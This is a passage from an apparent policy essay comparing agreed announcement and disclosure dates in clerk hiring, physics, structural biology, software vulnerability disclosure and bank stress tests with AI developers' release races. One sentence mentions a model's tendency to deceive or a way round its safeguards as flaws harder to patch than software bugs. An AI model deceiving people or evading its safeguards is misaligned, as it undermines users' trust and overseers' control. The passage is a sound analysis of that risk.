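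The judges set no date for 1991. A new plan in 1993 set a start date of 1 March, but the Judicial Conference dropped it in 1998 because not all judges followed it. *The Market for Federal Judicial Law Clerks* (Avery, Jolls and colleagues, 2001) puts the average life of such reforms at about three years.

Some law schools then copied the medical schools by holding back application materials, including faculty recommendations, until 1 February. Most gave up after a year. Unlike transcripts, which a school issues, recommendations come from individual professors, who have their own reasons to help a student get ahead. Alex Kozinski, an appeals judge who opposed the hiring plans, had pointed out years earlier that well-informed students asked professors to write to judges directly. Professors did so because a reputation for placing students with good judges helped them attract research assistants.

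Avery and colleagues surveyed appeals judges, and students at Chicago, Harvard, Stanford and Yale, about the 1999–2000 season, when no official date applied. Of about 100 students who had received an offer, 34% got their first one at the end of the interview. Some 42% answered their first offer immediately, 73% accepted it, and 68% never received a second. A quarter of the judges said they had required an answer within a day for at least one position, and one student described a judge whose offers expired after fifteen minutes. Only 26% of the students returned the survey, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. But the judges' answers support the students' accounts, with over half saying that competition had influenced when they made offers.

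Almost two-thirds of the judges had finished hiring by the end of January of the students' second year, so they typically saw only first-year grades. Avery and colleagues used data on one Harvard class of about 550 to check how much that matters. Of the 25 students with the best grades after the first year, 15 were still in the top 25 at graduation. Six of the ten students who had joined the top 25 by then had ranked between 42nd and 75th after the first year, probably too low for the best clerkships, and one of them graduated fourth.

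Judge Kozinski defended the race, arguing that early offers let less famous judges compete with those who have more prestige or sit closer to the leading law schools. A common hiring date takes this advantage away. A small AI developer could similarly object to a shared release date, because its model would have to compete for attention with those of the largest companies.

### An experiment with offers that expire at once

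An "exploding" offer is one that the candidate must accept immediately or lose. In *Market Culture*, Niederle and Roth (2009) tested in a laboratory whether such offers cause early hiring. In each market, five participants played firms, with qualities from 1 to 5, and six played applicants. Each firm could hire one applicant, and both then earned the product of their qualities in points. If the best firm hired the best applicant, whose quality was 6, each earned 30 points. Anyone left unmatched earned nothing.

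Each market lasted nine periods. At the start of periods 1, 4 and 7, each applicant received a random score from 1 to 10, visible to all firms. The total of the three scores determined the applicants' final ranking, from 1 to 6, so a firm that hired before period 7 had to guess how applicants would rank.

Niederle and Roth compared three sets of rules. The first let firms make exploding offers and did not let applicants go back on an acceptance. The second let applicants hold any offer until the end. The third also allowed exploding offers, but applicants who had accepted an offer could withdraw for a better one by losing one point. Each group played 20 markets, and the results below come from the last five, when players had experience.

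| Rules | Markets with no lasting acceptance until all scores were known | Joint earnings, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding offers, binding acceptances | 0% | 93% |
| Open offers only | 77% | 96% |
| Exploding offers, withdrawal allowed | 60% | 98% |

The three kinds of market looked alike in the first five rounds. With experience, players hired later under the second and third sets of rules but kept hiring early under the first. An applicant who can hold or withdraw from an early offer treats it as a fallback, so the firm gains little by making it. In the example of the two hospitals, A's April offer does little for A if the student can still choose B in May.

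The differences in joint earnings are small, partly because even a random allocation would have produced 75% of the maximum. (The earnings figures exclude one session in which an applicant never accepted an offer.) The effects on individual firms were much larger. Compared with the rules that allowed withdrawal, exploding offers with binding acceptances cut the best firm's earnings by 15% and raised the second-weakest firm's by 34%. This is consistent with Kozinski's argument and helps explain why some employers resist reform.

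Gastroenterology departments in hospitals put the idea into practice. An earlier match for trainees in the field had collapsed in the 1990s, and departments had gone back to making exploding offers nearly two years ahead. Many wanted a new match but feared that rivals would cheat. One organiser described their attitude as "if they cheat, then I will too!" The professional associations couldn't ban exploding offers, so they declared that applicants who had accepted one could withdraw their acceptance and enter the match. In June 2006, 121 of 154 eligible programmes took part, and they filled 98% of the positions they offered in the match. Niederle and Roth advised on the reform. It combined a right to withdraw with a central match, so its results don't show what either would have done alone.

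The right to withdraw may not be enough without a match. In Niederle and Roth's experiment, firms had three periods after the last score to make offers, so those that waited rarely ran out of time. Hospitals in the 1940s did run out of time, and giving students longer to answer offers made that worse.

For AI developers, the equivalent of a binding acceptance is a customer who can't easily switch to a competitor. Choi and colleagues count this difficulty in switching among the sources of first-mover advantage, so making it easier to switch would reduce the reward for an early release. It would do less to discourage early announcements, because press coverage lost to a competitor is harder to win back than customers.

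### The clerk plans of 2003 and 2019

In 2002, a large majority of federal appeals judges voted to hire no clerks until after Labor Day (early September) 2003, and then to hire only third-year students. Avery, Jolls and colleagues studied the new system, which set start dates for both considering and hiring applicants, in *The New Market for Federal Judicial Law Clerks* (2007). The system was an improvement in one respect, since judges could now see two full years of grades. For the first four years, most hiring moved to the new season. But Niederle and Roth report that many judges cheated on the exact opening time and that exploding offers became more common. Students most often said they had accepted an offer on the first permitted day.

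Niederle and Roth predicted in 2009 that a new date alone would not solve the problem, because judges could still make exploding offers and students almost never went back on a promise to a judge. By 2013 the plan was failing. Above the Law's *Clerkship hiring is getting earlier and earlier* (2013) reported that the organisers had moved the first date for third-year applications from 19 August to 28 June and combined the application and interview dates. Another Above the Law article called the plan "pretty much dead". Second-year students were emailing judges directly because OSCAR, the courts' online application system, would not release their applications. OSCAR then dropped the restriction and released them.

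The current plan dates from 2019, when judges first used it to hire students who had entered law school in 2017. Under OSCAR's *Federal Law Clerk Hiring Plan, 3rd and 4th Pilot Years* (2020), participating judges wait until the summer after a student's second year. In 2021 they could accept applications from noon on 14 June, and could contact, interview and hire students from noon the next day. The dates don't apply to graduates, whom judges may hire at any time, as OSCAR (2022) made explicit.

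The plan was still in use in June 2026, much longer than the three-year average, but many judges don't follow it. In his newsletter *Original Jurisdiction*, David Lat wrote in 2026 that the judges who do are mostly liberals or Democratic appointees. He also reported complaints that the one-day gap between applications and interviews caused a "mad scramble", and the organisers adjusted the timetable that year. According to an article published by Xira (2026), some conservative judges recruit students as early as their first semester, before they have law school grades to go on, and choose them by their involvement in the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' network.

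This political split may be one reason the plan has lasted. If conservative judges mainly want conservative students, their early offers take few candidates from the liberal judges who wait, so those judges have little to gain by hiring before the agreed date.

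## Rival scientists and the date of announcement

The hiring plans depended on dozens or even hundreds of employers keeping to one date. Scientists racing to a discovery often have only one serious rival, so a shared date ought to be easier to keep. Attempts in physics have had mixed results. In 1989, two groups in Utah discussed submitting their papers on the same day, but one of them went public the day before. In 2012, two teams searching for the Higgs boson successfully coordinated, announcing their results at the same seminar.

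### Cold fusion

Nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, normally takes place at millions of degrees. Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, electrochemists working at the University of Utah, believed they had achieved it at room temperature by running a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. They reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. At nearby Brigham Young University, the physicist Steven Jones was doing similar experiments but reported only small numbers of neutrons, a by-product of fusion, and no useful heat.

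The groups came into contact after Fleischmann and Pons applied to the US Department of Energy for funding in 1988 and the department sent their proposal to Jones for review. They feared that Jones was using their ideas, while he maintained that he had started his own work two years earlier. By early 1989 Jones was ready to publish and planned to speak at a physics meeting in May. Fleischmann and Pons wanted up to 18 more months, but waiting that long would let Jones announce first.

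The two sides met on 6 March. According to Brigham Young University, they agreed to send their papers to the journal *Nature* together on 24 March, by courier from Salt Lake City airport, and to say nothing in public before then. Utah's side disputed that it had promised to keep quiet. Utah also had more to lose by waiting, since patents on a new source of energy would have been worth a fortune, whereas Jones's neutrons had no commercial use.

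By the time the University of Utah held a press conference on 23 March, Fleischmann and Pons had sent a paper to a different journal, the *Journal of Electroanalytical Chemistry*. Jones faxed his own paper to *Nature* after the press conference.

Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment within days. Researchers at Georgia Tech announced that they had detected neutrons, then withdrew the claim when they found that their detector was reacting to heat. Groups at Caltech, MIT and Britain's Harwell laboratory found no convincing sign of fusion. At a meeting of the American Physical Society on 1 May, eight of the nine leading speakers said they considered the Utah claim dead. The state of Utah nevertheless opened a National Cold Fusion Institute in August, and it closed in 1991.

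Keeping to 24 March might have helped, because both papers would have gone to *Nature*'s referees before the publicity began, and the referees might have stopped or weakened the Utah claim. When Fleischmann and Pons did send *Nature* a paper, the referees raised questions and the pair withdrew it. But the two groups could have kept their agreement and still both been wrong, since other scientists never convincingly confirmed Jones's neutrons either.

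### The Higgs boson

Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and spent decades looking for it. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, built its Large Hadron Collider partly to find it. Two teams of about 3,000 scientists each, ATLAS and CMS, use separate detectors to record the collider's proton collisions.

A Higgs boson breaks up almost at once into other particles, such as a pair of photons. Physicists therefore look for a small excess of such events at one particular mass, on top of a large background. If they can see the excess while deciding which events to count, they may unintentionally choose rules that exaggerate it. This was a real danger by 2012, because both teams had reported hints at about the same mass the previous December. For the new data, they hid from themselves the range of masses where the particle might show up, and looked at it only after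 settling their rules with simulations and other data.

The teams also worked separately and kept their results confidential, though rumours circulated. On 4 July they presented one after the other at CERN. Each had found a new particle about 130 times as heavy as a proton, at a significance of about five standard deviations, the field's usual threshold for claiming a discovery. Background alone would produce an excess that strong about once in 3.5 million tries. Their papers came out in the same issue of a journal that September.

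Several things probably kept either team from announcing first. CERN ran the collider, so both teams received similar amounts of data at the same time and neither could build a long lead. CERN also organised the seminar and timed it for the opening of the field's main conference that year. Each team needed its members' approval before announcing anything, and those members would depend on CERN's machine for many years. Going first would also have been less valuable than usual, because a result from one detector might have come from a fault in that detector, and the second result made the first more believable.

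CERN's timetable applied only to its own teams. On 2 July, physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, announced the final results of the Higgs search at their own collider. Their signal of 2.9 standard deviations was too weak to claim a discovery, so CERN lost little credit, but with a stronger signal they could have claimed the discovery first.

The two Utah groups had none of CERN's advantages. They had different employers and no common laboratory, and one of them hoped for valuable patents. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most, but AI developers look more like the Utah groups. Each owns or rents its own computers, finishes on its own schedule and can sell what it announces. The shared date at CERN did not protect the teams from bias, because both could have presented exaggerated results on 4 July. Hiding the signal region was a separate precaution that a team could take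 without an agreement with a rival.

### What racing does to protein research

Cold fusion was an extreme case, so it is weak evidence of how much harm ordinary races do. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured that harm in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. To find a protein's shape, scientists usually crystallize the protein, fire X-rays at the crystals and build a model that fits the resulting pattern. They then deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that holds almost every solved structure.

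The archive is unusually good for studying races because it records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the structure. It also scores the quality of every structure. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into one index: how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the model fits data set aside for checking, and how many of the angles in the protein's chain are unrealistic. These scores don't depend on how important or famous the protein is.

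Hill and Stein couldn't observe how much each team feared a rival, so they predicted how often other papers would cite each structure. They reasoned that scientists can tell in advance which structures will bring recognition, and that those structures attract the most competitors. The predictions used only facts available before the work began: the type of protein, the organism it came from, the gene behind it and the number of earlier papers about it. Hill and Stein used a statistical procedure called LASSO to select the useful variables from more than 4,000 of this kind. The predictions explain about 18% of the variation in citations, which is modest but enough to separate promising structures from less promising ones.

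Teams raced over about 6% of the structures at the 10th percentile of predicted citations and nearly 10% of those at the 90th. The table lists the differences in speed and quality and the results of three further tests.

| Comparison | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least promising structures | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, minus the pattern among groups with little interest in being first | Over 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
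| Human against other proteins | About 2 months shorter | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Survey: a rival is very likely, against unlikely | 6 months shorter | 3.4% lower on an index of planned checks |

Adjusting for the size of the molecule, in case important proteins are harder to solve, reduced the quality gap in the first row by only about a tenth. A gap of about half a standard deviation remained when Hill and Stein compared structures from the same laboratory head, so it doesn't arise just because careless scientists choose fashionable proteins.

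The second row is a stronger test. Structural-genomics groups are consortia that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and only about a fifth of their structures appear in a journal. If quality fell only because promising proteins are harder to study, it should fall just as steeply for these groups, but it fell less than half as steeply. Hill and Stein treat the remaining gap of 0.4 as a conservative estimate of the effect of competition, because the consortia may also care a little about being first.

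Human proteins, in the third row, attract more races because they matter for medicine, and they are if anything slightly simpler than the rest. This test assumes that competition is the only reason their quality differs, which nobody can prove.

Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a half-finished project. Those told that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing planned to finish in 11 months, while those told that a rival was unlikely planned to take 17. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks. The larger cuts, of 5% to 10%, were to repeating key experiments and running additional ones. Researchers in nine other fields mostly answered similarly. The replies are only statements of intention, from a small fraction of the people invited, but Hill and Stein assigned the versions at random.

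The results for actual races fit less well. Structures that ended in a close race were only 0.018 standard deviations worse than the others, which could be chance. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that whether a race occurred is a poor measure of that fear. This is plausible, but it means their case rests more on predicted competition than on observed races.

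Elapsed time is also an imperfect measure of care. The structural-genomics groups typically deposited their results about seven months after collecting the data, and their work was no worse than that of other scientists, who took 20 months. The others took longer largely because they waited until they had a paper ready.

Other scientists' later structures of the same proteins eventually recover about three-quarters of the lost quality, but the first improvement takes 3.1 years on average. Improving a structure is also expensive because it usually requires new crystals and a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, at $120,000 per structure. The upper figure counts every repeated structure, including many that scientists might have redone anyway, and even the lower figure could include improvements that came from better equipment.

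Rushing is less wasteful when others can build on the rushed work. Hill and Stein contrast protein structures with a 1960 survey of egg proteins from over 700 species of bird. If the survey had been published a year early with half the species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating anything. Similarly, an AI developer that publishes an evaluation early with half its tests can add the others later, but tests run on an unfinished version of a model may need repeating on the final one.

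Structural biologists once had a custom for avoiding races. A scientist who announced that she had grown crystals of a protein could usually expect others to let her solve its structure. She could then take her time, and rivals did not need to agree on an announcement date. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained.

### The cost of coming second

How hard scientists race should depend on how much the loser loses. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured that loss with the same archive. The archive keeps a deposited structure secret until publication, or for a year if no paper appears. If a second team deposited a structure of the same protein before the first team's became public, the second team must have worked independently. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017.

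Projects that lost the race to publish did better than the popular image of a race suggests. About 85% of them appeared in a journal, only slightly fewer than among the winners. Losing projects were nearly 20% less likely than winners to appear in one of the ten leading journals, and they received 21% fewer citations, which gave the losing paper 44% of the two papers' combined total.

Winners were somewhat more likely to come from top universities, which may have helped them regardless of who was first, but Hill and Stein adjusted for this and many other differences. They also left out races decided by less than two weeks and pairs of papers that a journal published together, so their figures don't show how rivals share credit when they announce on the same day.

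A laboratory's share of citations depended on its reputation as well as on whether it was first. When a well-known laboratory beat a little-known one, it received 65% of their combined citations, and it still received 54% when it lost. Being first therefore raised either laboratory's share by about 11 percentage points.

Scientists expect much worse. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists about the risk of losing a race after they had submitted a paper.

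| | What scientists expected | What the archive showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

A 59% loss would leave the winner with 71% of the combined citations, close to the 70% first-mover share that Qi assumed for AI releases. The winner's measured share of citations is 56%. If scientists cut corners because they overestimate the prize, publishing the real figures might slow them down without any agreement on dates. However, only 9% of those invited answered the survey, and people who worry about losing races may have been more likely to reply.

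The fear of losing a race has some basis. Five years after losing one, scientists were about 6% less likely to be depositing structures, and their later work received 20% fewer citations (34% fewer for novices). These figures cover only teams that had finished their work when a rival published. Teams that lost at an earlier stage took 1.4 years longer to deposit their work, and used the time to add more structures and analysis.

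### Protection for second-place papers

The second paper loses citations mostly because of the journal it appears in. Hill and Stein found a citation gap of only 4% between winners and losers published in the same journal. Editors of leading journals rarely accept a paper if a rival published the result before it was submitted. Journals could therefore make second place more attractive by changing their rules, and several have done so.

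*The importance of being second* (2018), an editorial in *PLOS Biology*, promised to consider papers that confirm or extend a rival's recent result if they are submitted within six months of the rival's paper appearing in a journal or as a preprint. The editors argued that a result deserves more confidence when two groups reach it independently, and that such accidental replication is better than a costly repeat years later. The second paper must still meet the journal's standards for depth and potential impact.

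PLOS later extended the rule to all six of its journals that select papers for novelty, in a blog post with the same title, *The importance of being second*. Its current policy, set out in *Complementary Research*, also protects authors against any rival paper that comes out after they submit.

EMBO Press, another publisher, starts scooping protection even earlier, on the day the authors post a preprint, according to ASAPbio's *The EMBO Journal announces "extended scooping protection" for preprints* (2016). EMBO's *New policies on preprints and extended scooping protection* explains that the journals affiliated with Review Commons, a peer-review service, later adopted a similar common policy.

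In *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, Vale and Hyman distinguish disclosure, the release of a discovery to the world, from validation, its assessment by other scientists. Protecting preprints separates the two steps. Scientists who have secured credit by disclosing can take longer over validation, but they also have a reason to disclose sooner, so the race may simply move from the journal to the preprint. AI developers already disclose first and leave validation for later, and an AI version of preprint protection would encourage them to continue.

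The six-month window roughly matches the time scientists cut from their projects because of competition. The biologists in the survey planned to save six months when they feared a rival, and in the archive, competition appears to shorten real projects by two to four months. Scientists who trusted the promise could therefore do the work properly and still submit in time. But the promise covers only the journals that make it, so it does little for someone who hoped to publish in a more prestigious one.

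There is little evidence that protection changes behaviour. The citation figures in *Scooped!* cover papers up to 2013, before PLOS made its policy formal. In a 2021 simulation by Leonid Tiokhin and two colleagues, competition to be first pushed scientists towards smaller and less reliable studies, and larger rewards for second place weakened that effect. Tiokhin said in Lab Manager's *How to foster innovation in science* that rewarding priority has some benefits but may tempt scientists to cut corners. The simulation shows that the idea is coherent, but real scientists may not believe the promise of protection or even know about it.

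Kim and Corn (2018), in *Sometimes you're the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped*, describe from both sides a case in which their groups reached overlapping results. The second group submitted its paper to *PLOS Biology* within days of the first group's publication, and both leaders thought the outcome was good for everyone. But to submit so soon, the second group must have been almost finished already, so the case can't show that protection against being scooped led anyone to slow down.

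In AI, nobody controls credit the way journal editors do. A benchmark's operator could list every developer that reached a given score within six months as joint first, but reporters and customers could ignore the list.

Protection may also make it easier for rivals to agree on a common date. A laboratory that waits for a rival risks, as Jones did in 1989, that the rival will break the agreement, but the damage is smaller if a journal still welcomes the second paper. *eLife* has its own version of this protection, and its editorial *Beyond scoops to best practices* reports a trend towards rival laboratories submitting their papers together and announcing their findings jointly.

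## Agreed disclosure dates for software flaws

When two laboratories agree on a publication date, each depends on the other to keep it. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a company's software is in a stronger position, because she can set a date herself and publish even if the company isn't ready. Researchers and software companies have worked with such dates for more than 25 years.

### From private report to publication

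A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software should prevent, such as reading someone else's files. The usual way to deal with one is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (Manion, 2018) divides this process into five phases. Manion managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates disclosures. First, someone finds the flaw. Second, the finder reports it privately to the vendor (the company or project that maintains the software) or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Third, the vendor confirms the flaw and judges how serious it is. Fourth, the vendor writes and tests a fix, or patch. Fifth, the parties publish the flaw and the patch so that users know to install the patch.

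Keeping a flaw secret protects users only if the vendor uses the time to fix it. According to Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, for over a decade Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Many patches took more than six months and some never came, so Project Zero now gives vendors 90 days. CERT/CC (2000) had already adopted a 45-day limit, which took effect on 9 October 2000. That limit applies even if no patch exists, though CERT/CC allows some negotiation.

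Suppose a researcher reports a flaw on 1 March. Under the 45-day rule, CERT/CC would publish it on 15 April. Project Zero would publish on 30 May if there were still no patch, or wait up to 14 more days if the vendor had committed to releasing one within that time. If the vendor released a patch on 10 April, Project Zero would give users 30 days to install it and publish the details on 10 May.

Project Zero has adjusted these rules several times. Before 2020 it could publish as soon as a patch appeared. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reported that it then began waiting the full 90 days by default, partly to encourage thorough patches. It added the 30 days for users in 2021. Willis (2025) announced a trial in July in which Project Zero reveals within about a week that it has reported a flaw. The notice names the vendor, the product and the deadline,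 but gives no technical details. It is mainly meant to alert companies that build on the vendor's product and will have to pass the patch on to their own users. It also lets anyone see when a vendor is running late.

If the deadline passes without a patch, the vendor may be somewhat embarrassed, but its users, who had no say in the deadline, bear most of the risk. Project Zero argues that the added risk is small because turning one of its reports into a practical attack usually takes much more work, and vendors tend to release a patch soon after missing a deadline. This is the team's own assessment, and it applies less well to flaws that are easy to exploit. Waiting indefinitely for a patch would also put users at risk, since attackers sometimes find the same flaw independently.

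### Whether deadlines speed up patches

Vendors nearly always meet Project Zero's deadlines. Project Zero introduced the 14-day extension in February 2015. Of 1,927 flaws it reported between then and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. But these figures don't show how quickly vendors would have acted without a deadline.

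In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to estimate how disclosure affects patching. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought a patch forward by almost 29 days. The blog The Shape of Code (2016) plotted data from 2001 to 2003 that they had released, and compared the result with the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. However, a simple plot doesn't adjust for the severity of the flaws, and Arora and colleagues found that vendors patched severe ones faster. A more important limitation is that they estimated the effect of actual disclosure, not of a deadline that threatens it.

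Project Zero's figures on patching times cover a period when its deadline was already in force. Schoen (2022) reported the following averages, with the number of flaws in brackets.

| Vendor | Days to fix, 2019 | Days to fix, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 (61) | 64 (11) |
| Microsoft | 85 (46) | 76 (16) |
| Google | 49 (26) | 53 (17) |
| Linux | 32 (12) | 15 (5) |
| All others | 63 (54) | 29 (14) |
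| Total | 67 (199) | 52 (63) |

If each group's share of the reports had stayed at its 2019 level, about two-thirds of the overall fall would have come from the "all others" row. Schoen warns that the change in that row may reflect a different choice of products to examine. The larger vendors improved only modestly, and Google got slightly slower.

Project Zero also says that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy. But it concedes that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that have no deadline. Deadlines therefore probably speed up work on the flaws they cover, but they may do so partly by delaying work on other flaws. An AI developer with a fixed date for one safety document might similarly take staff away from checks that have no date.

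### Microsoft's monthly patch day

Microsoft used to release patches whenever they were ready, which made it hard for companies to plan their installation. In 2003 it moved to a regular schedule, now the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. This lets customers have staff ready to test and install many patches together. According to Microsoft's *Reflecting on 20 years of Patch Tuesday* (2023), the practice spread to other hardware and software companies, and Microsoft coordinates updates with the chip makers AMD and Intel.

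Software companies joined a common date for disclosing flaws and releasing patches, though no treaty or regulator required it. The date was probably easy to establish because, unlike AI developers, these companies don't compete to release first and have customers who benefit when releases arrive together.

A patch that is ready just after the monthly release date may have to wait four weeks for the next one. Schoen suspects that this cycle helps explain why Microsoft took 83 days on average to fix a flaw over 2019–2021, while Google took 44. But if patches become ready at random times, the average wait is about 15 days, well under half of the 39-day difference. A vendor's scheduled release could also fall just after Project Zero's disclosure deadline, for example by two days, so Project Zero introduced a 14-day extension. Microsoft used it for 15 of 80 flaws.

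Attackers can plan around a known date. An attack that begins just after patch day may have a month before the next regular patches. SC Media's *2 minutes on…Hackers hit Patch Tuesday* reported that security staff had begun to speak of "Exploit Wednesday", and that some attacks now appeared up to a week before patch day. But Nextgov's *Busting the Myth of 'Exploit Wednesday'* (2007) reported that a McAfee researcher found no sign in the statistics that attackers timed their releases this way.

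Krebs on Security's *A Record Breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026* (2026) reported that a hostile researcher who uses the name Nightmare Eclipse published an attack on Windows immediately after Microsoft's monthly patch release that June, and promised more for the July date. This single campaign doesn't establish a general pattern, but it does show that a release calendar can be useful to people who never agreed to it. An AI developer outside a shared release calendar could similarly launch just after a common date, when the members' next chance to respond was months away.

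### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

Disclosing a flaw in one company's product usually involves one researcher and one vendor, and Manion considers this largely a solved problem. Disclosure is much harder when many companies have to act together. In June 2017, Project Zero told the chip makers Intel, AMD and ARM about flaws in their processors, later known as Meltdown and Spectre, that could let a program read passwords and other private data from a computer's memory. The chip makers could not deal with the flaws alone, because companies such as Microsoft and Apple also had to change their operating systems.

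The companies initially accepted Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline. As the scale of the work became clear, they and Google extended the embargo to 9 January 2018, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*. Public clues appeared from November, press reports followed, and Google published the details on 3 January, six days early. The flaws had stayed secret for 216 days, the longest of the ten cases in which Project Zero lists an extension.

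One engineer told All About Circuits that some were still testing their patches because they had expected another week. Several patches caused new problems. Some computers with AMD processors would not start, Intel's update made machines unstable, and an early patch for Windows 7 introduced another serious vulnerability. Manion attributes these problems to both the technical difficulty of the work and the lost time, so keeping to 9 January might have prevented only some of them.

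The embargo also kept information about the flaws from people who needed it. SecurityWeek reported, based on the companies' letters to Congress, that none of them told CERT/CC or US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, before the flaws became public. Cloud companies outside the group, such as DigitalOcean, were unprepared. Intel defended the secrecy, saying it gave companies time to develop patches. Vendors also pointed out that telling one government early raises the question of which others to tell. Microsoft had a programme that gave selected governments five days' notice, but the flaws became public six days early, before that notice was due.

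Manion judged the process reasonably successful but too focused on preventing leaks. Admitting more organisations makes a leak more likely, so he recommended shorter embargoes for larger groups. CERT/CC notifies more widely, and he knew of only a few leaks in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. Coordinators sometimes leave out a vendor known to publish quickly, which works because a vendor that doesn't know about a flaw can't reveal it. Leaving a developer out of an agreed calendar of AI releases would not work, because the developer would still have its own model to launch.

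Competing companies kept a flaw secret for seven months until an agreed disclosure date. Each had vulnerable products or customers, so none had much to gain by disclosing it first. AI developers might cooperate in the same way over a trick that defeats the safeguards on several companies' models. They would have no stake in keeping to an agreed date for announcing a competitor's record test score, because the score is good news only for that competitor.

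### Warnings that cannot wait

Disclosure policies allow exceptions to fixed dates so that urgent warnings aren't held back. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* permits earlier publication if attackers are already using a flaw or the threat is especially serious. Google shortens its 90-day deadline to seven days in cases of active attack. Microsoft can release a patch outside its monthly schedule.

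Google's exception is triggered by an event that outsiders can often confirm. This reduces the distrust that arises when one competitor asks the others to change a date because of evidence only it has seen. Also, a researcher or coordinator often decides whether to publish early, so the vendor can't simply veto the warning.

The public warning about a flaw and its patch can come at different times. On 1 July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to its list of flaws under attack. Microsoft released the patch in its regular monthly update on 14 July, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The warning gave users 13 days to watch for intrusions or restrict access before the patch arrived. It is unclear whether Microsoft could have produced a sound patch sooner.

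The exceptions help only once someone has noticed an attack, and skilled attackers try to avoid notice. Google also doesn't always keep to seven days. Four of Project Zero's ten extensions concerned flaws under attack, and three of those ran to about 100 days, although users may have received patches before the details came out.

Exceptions still answer most of the objection if the rule defines the trigger in advance and lets someone other than the vendor act on it. The trigger is harder to define for AI. A developer may discover before release that its model could help with a serious crime, though nobody has yet used it for one. An exception triggered only by actual harm would come too late, so an AI rule would need to specify which test results count as urgent.

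### Flaws found by AI, and flaws in AI

So far, Google and Microsoft have handled flaws found by AI under their existing procedures. Google's 2025 trial also covers Big Sleep, an AI-based project run by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, and Big Sleep's reports carry the same 90-day deadline. In May 2026, Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) said that AI was finding more flaws, that the monthly patch date would stay, and that customers should expect more urgent patches between dates.

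The number of flaws fixed in each release has since grown. Microsoft fixed about 200 in its June 2026 release and at least 570 in July. By September the number was 964, according to the security company Security Arsenal, which cited an analysis by another firm, Tenable. Adobe, Cisco, Mozilla and Oracle have responded by releasing patches more often, with Adobe moving to two release dates a month in July.

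AI can shorten the time that users have to install patches. Attackers study patches to learn what was wrong, and Google Cloud found that even before current AI models, some attacks followed within hours or days. Satnam Narang of Tenable told Krebs on Security that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had produced demonstration attacks for 13 of 14 known flaws that had been rated low for likelihood of exploitation. Microsoft urges customers to install updates as soon as possible. Krebs on Security suggested that ordinary users might wait a few days, because a very large update is more likely to break something. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but the growing volume of patches makes them harder to reconcile.

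If a researcher's AI tool can find a flaw, an attacker with a comparable tool may find it during a 90-day disclosure period, which is a reason to shorten the period. But vendors also have many more reports to handle, and giving them less time could lead to worse patches.

Flaws in AI products can go through the same process when they resemble ordinary software flaws. Microsoft's July release fixed a flaw in its Copilot assistant that scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity. A flaw in a model's behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive or a way round its safeguards, fits this process less well. The developer may have to retrain the model, which can change its behaviour elsewhere, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

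An agreed disclosure date could still force the developer to respond in public. In the Belfer Center study described earlier, companies gave no adequate public response to most outside findings of significant risk. If each finding had come with a date for publishing it alongside the developer's reply, outsiders could at least have seen which companies had failed to answer. But Project Zero can enforce its dates because it can usually examine software without the vendor's permission. An AI evaluator who published against a developer's wishes could lose access to that developer's unreleased models.

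## Bank stress tests published on one day

Bank supervisors can publish a bad result without losing access, because the law requires banks to open their books to them. In 2009, American supervisors examined 19 banks at the same time and released all the results together. European supervisors ran similar tests in 2010 and 2011, but some banks that passed collapsed within months.

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. Losses first reduce the bank's capital, which is roughly the money that belongs to its shareholders. A bank that has made $100 of loans with $92 of other people's money has $8 of capital, so if it loses more than $8 it can't repay everyone. Supervisors want to know how much capital would remain after the recession.

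### Nineteen banks and one scenario

According to Liberty Street Economics (2011), investors in early 2009 didn't know what many assets were worth, which banks held them, or how the government would treat a bank that was short of capital. Ordinary bank examinations couldn't answer these questions for investors, because supervisors examined banks one at a time, with varying assumptions, and kept the results confidential.

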